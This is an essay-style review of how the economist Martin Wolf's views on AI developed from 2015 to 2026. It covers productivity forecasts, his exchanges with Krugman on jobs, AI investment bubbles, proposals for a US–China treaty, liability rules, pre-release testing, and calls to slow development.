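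For jobs, he relied on a paper by David Autor of MIT and his co-authors, who distinguish technology that augments labour from technology that automates it. A spreadsheet augments an accountant, who can do more for each client and may find more clients, whereas a self-service till automates a cashier's work. Autor and his colleagues found that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940, but that new kinds of work appear only where technology augments labour. Since about 1980, automation had been reducing demand for labour faster than before, while augmentation had not been increasing it any faster. The new jobs had also moved from the middle of the pay scale to the top and, to a lesser extent, the bottom.

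He cited an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) might raise American labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16 per cent over ten years. Adding 1.5 points to the 1.3 per cent a year that Gordon found for 2004 to 2012 would give growth of 2.8 per cent, faster than the 2.3 per cent of the great age of invention. That would make Wolf's 2015 forecast badly wrong. But the estimate was a guess made in 2023, when few firms had used the technology, and the bank was unsure when the gains would come.

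Goldman Sachs also estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 18 per cent of work worldwide. It thought office, legal and engineering jobs were the most exposed, and building and repair work the least. Frey and Osborne had expected nearly the opposite, that highly skilled people would be the safest. Like Brynjolfsson and McAfee in 2015, Wolf remarked that people, unlike horses, have votes, and he saw the political danger of pushing the middle classes down the income scale.

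He did not think governments could do much to control AI. A medicine has a known target, the human body, and a known purpose, so a regulator can test whether it works. AI is a general purpose technology, which changes most of the economy, and he thought predicting its effects was as hopeless as predicting the effects of the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also thought one country could not stop the others. China gave up projecting naval power in 1433, but other countries did not, and they eventually defeated it. He compared humanity to a species of competing Doctor Faustuses and concluded that the AI revolution "will roll on". The Chinese example explains why a country cannot usefully stop alone, but it doesn't prove that countries cannot agree to stop together, and Wolf gave no argument for his claim that they would not agree.

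### Davos and the test of general relativity

In January 2025, Wolf returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had called for effective global limits on AI. In *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think*, Wolf (2025) thought it unlikely that America and China would work together on such limits, partly because they disagreed about how to use the technology.

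Hassabis impressed him most on science. DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Hassabis's rule of thumb was that finding one structure takes a student an entire PhD, so at five years each, finding them all would take a billion years of work. Wolf concluded that medicine might make the next 50 to 100 years of normal progress in five to ten. He borrowed the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacentre" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but questioned the word "geniuses". He proposed testing whether an AI given all of physics up to 1906, and nothing later, could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity.

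Hassabis has a similar test, which Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026, but his allows the machine everything known up to 1911. That includes Einstein's realisation in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight, the idea from which he built the theory. Wolf's test would require the machine to think of that idea itself. His test is also difficult to run, because the machine would have to learn only from old texts, which are far fewer than modern ones. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof weakened Wolf's doubt about genius but did not meet his test, because a human had posed the problem in 1859 and the test requires a new theory of nature.

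Wolf thought such problem-solving could speed up growth whether or not it counted as genius. He noted that total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour or capital does not explain, had risen only modestly in recent decades. He then recalled his 2015 article and wrote that the next few years "might at last prove me wrong". He also remembered saying that everything must change if the singularity was near, but in 2015 he had written only that truly intelligent machines would change "many things", and that he could hardly imagine the singularity.

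### The conversation with Krugman

Wolf discussed all this with Paul Krugman on 20 June 2025, in a conversation Krugman later published as *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*. This time Wolf himself used Paul David's argument about electricity. Electricity took about forty years to transform industry, he said, so AI's effects might be larger than many people expected but also slower. Krugman explained that electricity took so long because firms got the full benefit of electric motors only after they had moved from cramped six-storey mills, each built around one steam engine, to sprawling single-storey factories and reorganised the work.

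Krugman thought he ought to agree with Wolf about the lag, but he saw companies rushing to install AI before anyone had proved it useful, and making his search engine worse in the process. Wolf replied that AI was cheap and easy to try, because a firm could ask it the questions it used to ask a law clerk or a middling consultant. This explains the rush well, but it weakens his comparison with electricity, because firms may not need forty years if they can use AI without rebuilding anything.

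They differed more over wages. Both knew that earlier machines had destroyed jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment. Playing devil's advocate, Wolf asked what would happen if machines did most analytical work and robots also improved. People might still find jobs, but the marginal product of much of the labour force (what one more worker adds to output) might be little above subsistence. Employers have no reason to pay a worker more than the worker adds, so full employment would not prevent poverty. Something similar happened to horses, whose work became worth less than the cost of keeping them.

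Krugman granted that AI could cause mass unemployment but thought it unlikely, because machines had never done so before. David Ricardo had worried about machinery two centuries earlier. The United States produced more coal in 2000 than in the 1940s with 85 per cent fewer miners, without causing mass unemployment. In June 2025 Krugman also thought that robot plumbers were a long way off and that AI lacked common sense. His historical evidence is strong for machines that replace one kind of work at a time, but it is less useful against Wolf's question, which supposes that machines can also do the work people would move into.

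Wolf was more willing than Krugman to believe that the technology itself was important. He cited its scientific uses, crediting Hassabis, whom he said he had got to know quite well. On jobs he drew on Autor, whom he had interviewed that April for the Financial Times podcast *Martin Wolf talks to David Autor* (2025). Autor had told him that Chinese imports destroyed jobs in particular towns, whereas the effects of AI would probably be spread widely, which should make adjustment easier. Krugman wondered about New York and London, where so many people in finance work on spreadsheets.

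Wolf also feared that AI would give a few technology companies even more money and political influence. Krugman thought today's great fortunes came mostly from network effects, where people use a service because everybody else does, and he did not know whether AI would strengthen those effects. Wolf saw the sudden rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that size might matter less than people assumed, but he still thought the established firms were very well placed, because few others could afford the investment.

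Finally, Wolf worried about graduates. About 5 per cent of young British people went to university when he did, and now about 40 per cent do, largely because there are more of the jobs that AI might take. If those jobs disappeared, he expected many educated people to be angry, in countries whose politics were already troubled. Krugman was more cheerful. He had grown up on a street where plumbers lived beside middle managers like his father, and he thought AI might bring back that sort of equality. But it would do so partly by making graduates' skills less valuable, and Wolf feared their anger.

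## What he has argued about AI since June 2026

In June 2026 Wolf wrote about AI three weeks running. The first column, *A guide for the perplexed on AI*, came out on 3 June, and a blog reprinted it as *Martin Wolf on the AI Bubble*. Its title comes from the *Guide for the Perplexed*, a work on revelation and philosophy by the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. Wolf admits that he knows next to nothing about AI, but he writes that even the greatest sage cannot fully understand God, and he does not see why failing to understand AI should stop him from trying.

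### Boon, bane or bubble

Wolf asks whether AI is a boon, a bane or a bubble. He starts with bubbles and describes two kinds. In the first, a technology is important but nobody can estimate the returns, so investors bid up shares and companies build too much. The crash ruins many of them but leaves something useful behind, such as the railway tracks of the nineteenth century or the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s. In the second, there is nothing of value behind the investment. When the Mississippi and South Sea bubbles burst in France and England in the early eighteenth century, some people lost their money and little else changed.

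He tentatively concludes that AI is real and that the market for it is bubbly. Today's models impress him, especially as agents, which carry out tasks in addition to answering questions. Anthropic's revenue is rising very fast. Profits at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, have soared along with its share price. Cisco's shares rose similarly in the dotcom boom, but its net income only doubled in the two years to July 2000.

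Nvidia is the weaker example because its profits come largely from companies building data centres. Those profits show that the investment surge is large, but not that it will pay off, and they would fall if the surge stopped. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use AI, so it is better evidence that the technology is worth something. Wolf concedes that Nvidia's profits and Anthropic's revenue may not last. A crash might also leave less behind than the railway boom did, because track lasts for decades and an AI chip is out of date within a few years.

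Wolf also cites an analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics suggesting that AI is already producing a huge hidden jump in American output. He dismissed a similar argument about computers in 2015, and he does not explain why hidden gains should count for more this time.

The blogger who reprinted the column inserted a Marxist objection that Wolf confuses usefulness with profit, and that AI may produce many useful things without producing profits. But Wolf allows for this, since his first kind of bubble is a useful technology that disappoints its investors. He also says nobody can tell whether the markets have judged future profits correctly.

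The economist Jim O'Neill (2026), in *忽视了显而易见风险的AI投资者们* (roughly, "The AI investors who overlooked obvious risks"), describes a mass sell-off of AI shares the day after the American midterm elections of 3 November. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 7 November 2026) warns that the longer the investment surge and its financial engineering continue, the more damage their end will do. Both of Wolf's kinds of bubble end in a crash, so falling share prices are not enough to distinguish them.

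With ChatGPT's help, Wolf listed ten boons and ten banes of AI. The boons include better healthcare, faster science and far higher productivity, and the banes include loss of human control, new pathogens, mass unemployment and mass surveillance. He finds both lists entirely plausible, but they don't include how likely each item is, so they can't be used to judge whether the boons outweigh the banes. He instead bases his conclusion on the scale of the change. AI might alter almost everything, he writes, and if humanity had any collective sense and the capacity to stop itself, it would "pause the whole thing". He thinks it has neither. In 2023 he had predicted that AI would roll on, and he now adds that a pause would be wiser.

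He is pessimistic for two reasons. First, businesses and governments are competing, and he assumes that somebody will do whatever the technology makes possible, good or bad. Second, he thinks the best-known successes in controlling dangerous things, nuclear weapons and new drugs, cannot be precedents for AI. Only states have owned nuclear weapons so far, while private companies also own AI, and AI, unlike new drugs, has too many uses to count as a single class of products.

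### The right to comment, and the two races

Some people told Wolf he had no right to comment because he was not an expert. He answers them in the second column, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (10 June), which The Irish Times reprinted. A democracy is "a shared political project", he writes, so everyone has a right to debate how to manage dangerous technologies such as the atomic bomb and now AI. He adds that the tech titans who claim the right to decide such things surely lost it after the damage social media did to young people and to sound information.

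His reply shows that he is entitled to comment on AI, not that he is right. Citizens can decide how much risk to accept, or who should pay for damage, without knowing how a model works, but they cannot settle by vote whether a model could help someone design a pathogen. Wolf writes mostly about what citizens can decide, and relies on others, including the AI companies, for his account of the technical dangers.

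The software entrepreneur Charles Ferguson had made a more pointed complaint in February. In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, published by Basis Point Insight, he accuses economists of predicting gradual productivity gains and dismissing extreme scenarios, good or bad. That describes Wolf fairly well in 2015, but not in 2026. Ferguson is equally critical of technologists. In the version The Jakarta Post published, he recalls his own certainty, thirty years ago, that web software would liberate everyone, and he sees the same naivety in the young founders of AI companies. This helps Wolf's case, since people who can build a technology may be poor judges of its effects on society.

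Wolf sorts the harms into three rough groups: a collapse in fundamental human values, some huge specific dangers, and widespread disruption. In the first group, he wonders whether people will still make the effort to understand things once machines think for them, but he gives most space to accountability. Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, had announced a "non-human corporation". The law already treats a company as a person, but a court can imprison a chief executive who commits crimes. Wolf asks what the equivalent punishment would be for a program that cannot suffer or bleed, and who would answer for war crimes if AI directed robot armies.

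The dangers include lethal pathogens and attacks on the computer systems on which almost everything now depends. He had a recent example in Anthropic's model Mythos. Scientific American reports that the company declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software.

Wolf borrows an argument from the historian Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution to explain why nobody is controlling all this. AI companies are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. The US government leaves its companies alone largely because it fears falling behind China, so Ferguson thinks the two countries have to reach an agreement before anyone can control the companies. Wolf therefore proposes "some sort of AI disarmament treaty" between them, which he says could make everybody feel more secure.

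Both countries might want a treaty and still not keep it, as some invented scores show. Suppose each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other country does, a country gets one more point by racing, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Suppose a treaty then takes 2 points from a country caught cheating, and the chance of catching it is p. If the other country keeps the treaty, cheating earns 4 − 2p points on average and complying earns 3, so complying is better only if p is more than one half.

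Inspectors would find it harder to check what a program in a data centre is learning to do than to count missile silos. A government has more reason to cheat if it believes that the winner of the race will dominate the loser for good. If being the only one to race is worth 10 points, the same penalty would not deter a government from cheating even if inspectors always caught it.

The treaty also has to overcome an objection Wolf himself raised the previous week, that companies as well as states own AI. A treaty between governments could still work if each government enforced it on its own companies. Ferguson's argument gives Washington a reason to enforce it once China has signed, but doesn't show that Washington could.

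Wolf thinks regulation will "in all probability" fail. The only good news he offers is that people are worried. He says they are right to think the future is too important to leave to a few "tech masters", and that their fear might make regulation possible.

### Liability, testing, a global agreement and shared gains

Wolf sets out his remedies in *We have to manage the AI revolution* (17 June), which appeared in The Irish Times and on FT Chinese, the Financial Times's Chinese site. He begins with Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself*, in which the company says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Taken far enough, this could lead to a system that designs its own successor. The company adds that it has not reached that point and may never do so, but thinks slowing down would probably be good if possible. Wolf comments that if even Anthropic is afraid, everyone else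 has more reason to be.

That inference assumes that Anthropic's call to slow down is sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was, and that Anthropic's chief executive wants to keep going at full speed. A company can gain from people thinking its product is dangerously powerful. But Giansiracusa shares Wolf's pessimism about a pause, which he calls "literally impossible".

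Wolf takes seriously the sceptics' case about AI's effect on jobs. His colleague John Burn-Murdoch had found that AI is producing many more apps but that people's use of apps has not risen to match. The International Labour Organization concluded in 2025 that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of employment is in the most exposed group. Against this, Wolf quotes the technology investor Vinod Khosla, who is certain that AI will do 80 per cent of the valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs, which is 64 per cent of all work if all jobs count equally.

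The gap between 3.3 and 64 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the ILO was measuring which occupations generative AI affects most, whereas Khosla was forecasting what later systems will do. Wolf doubts that change will come as fast as Khosla thinks but agrees with him about preparing for it, because "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency".

Other economists were just as divided. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. It also reports that in July more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement calling for action. FEE, a free-market foundation, attacked the statement in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), which says the signatories included Krugman and Niall Ferguson and agreed that AI could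 bring "large-scale job displacement" along with higher living standards. Krugman had told Wolf a year earlier that mass unemployment was unlikely. The two views are compatible if displaced workers find other jobs, but he seems more worried than he was. The foundation replies that people have long feared new technology, which is true but doesn't show that they are wrong to fear AI.

Wolf's first remedy is to make owners, managers and officials criminally and civilly liable for damage that AI causes. Suppose a company with £1 million of capital uses a program that earns £2 million a year but has a 5 per cent chance each year of doing £100 million of damage. The damage averages £5 million a year, so society would be better off without the program. But the owners can lose only the £1 million they put in, an average loss of £50,000 a year, so they will want to keep using it. The risk of prison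 gives managers a better reason to find out what the program can do.

Wolf does not say how far liability should extend. Taken literally, liability for owners would cover anyone whose pension fund holds the shares. Liability also comes too late for the worst cases, because no company or manager could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Wolf also wants AI software to be tested before release. He writes that governments do not let drug companies sell medicines without suitable testing, and that "something similar should apply to new AI software". Two weeks earlier, he had written that drug controls could not be a precedent for AI.

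The two statements are compatible. On 3 June Wolf was asking whether success with drugs is a reason to expect success with AI. On 17 June he was asking who should bear the burden of proof, and his rule is that the maker must show a product is safe before selling it, rather than the public having to show afterwards that it did harm. Someone can support that rule and still expect governments to struggle to apply it.

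They would struggle because AI, unlike a medicine, has no single purpose to test, as Wolf had said in 2023 and repeated on 3 June. Regulators could still test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or breaks into protected computers. Such tests would deal with some of the specific dangers Wolf raised but do little for people who lose their jobs or stop thinking for themselves. Wolf would therefore have done better to say which part of the problem his comparison with medicines fits.

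Testing before release might also come too late, because a company can use a new model to develop the next one long before it sells either. Anthropic worries about this. A rule that copied the one for medicines too closely would not cover models that companies use only internally, so regulators would need to examine those too.

Wolf wants the tests and the liability rules to apply worldwide, because a company that submits to them alone will lose to competitors that do not. The European Union may have to act first, and he thinks this may not be a bad thing, since people around the world trust it to regulate AI better than America or China would. Ideally, though, America and China would be the "keystones" of an agreement. O'Neill, a former British Treasury minister and chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, reached a similar view in November. He thinks global regulation is necessary however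 hard it is to negotiate, and wants middle powers and the global South to take part as well.

Finally, Wolf wants a good part of the extra income and wealth to be shared. He fears that AI will eventually devastate the labour market and concentrate economic power, and so political power, in very few hands, and he says that an autocratic overthrow of democracy is already happening. In 2014 he proposed a basic income and named the taxes that would pay for it, but in 2026 he names no taxes. He also leaves open how to share gains between countries, which matters if AI replaces a clerk in Manila and the profits go to California.

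### Slowing down

By September, some people at AI companies were asking others to slow the race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. These calls for restraint make Giansiracusa's suspicion of Anthropic a little less persuasive, although OpenAI may also gain from a reputation for building powerful machines.

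Wolf returned to the subject in *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), which The Irish Times published on 21 September. According to the summary line under the headline, slowing innovation will be hard "both practically and politically" but is "the right decision". In June he had written that humanity was incapable of a pause. A slowdown is a smaller request, and it may have looked more realistic once the companies were asking for it too.

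On 29 September President Trump signed an AI safety accord with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Huxiu's *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026) notes, and national, so it is not the global agreement Wolf asked for. Three days earlier the American and Chinese governments had announced plans for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next talks due in November. This is closer to what Wolf proposed in June, though a dialogue does not oblige either country to hold anything back.
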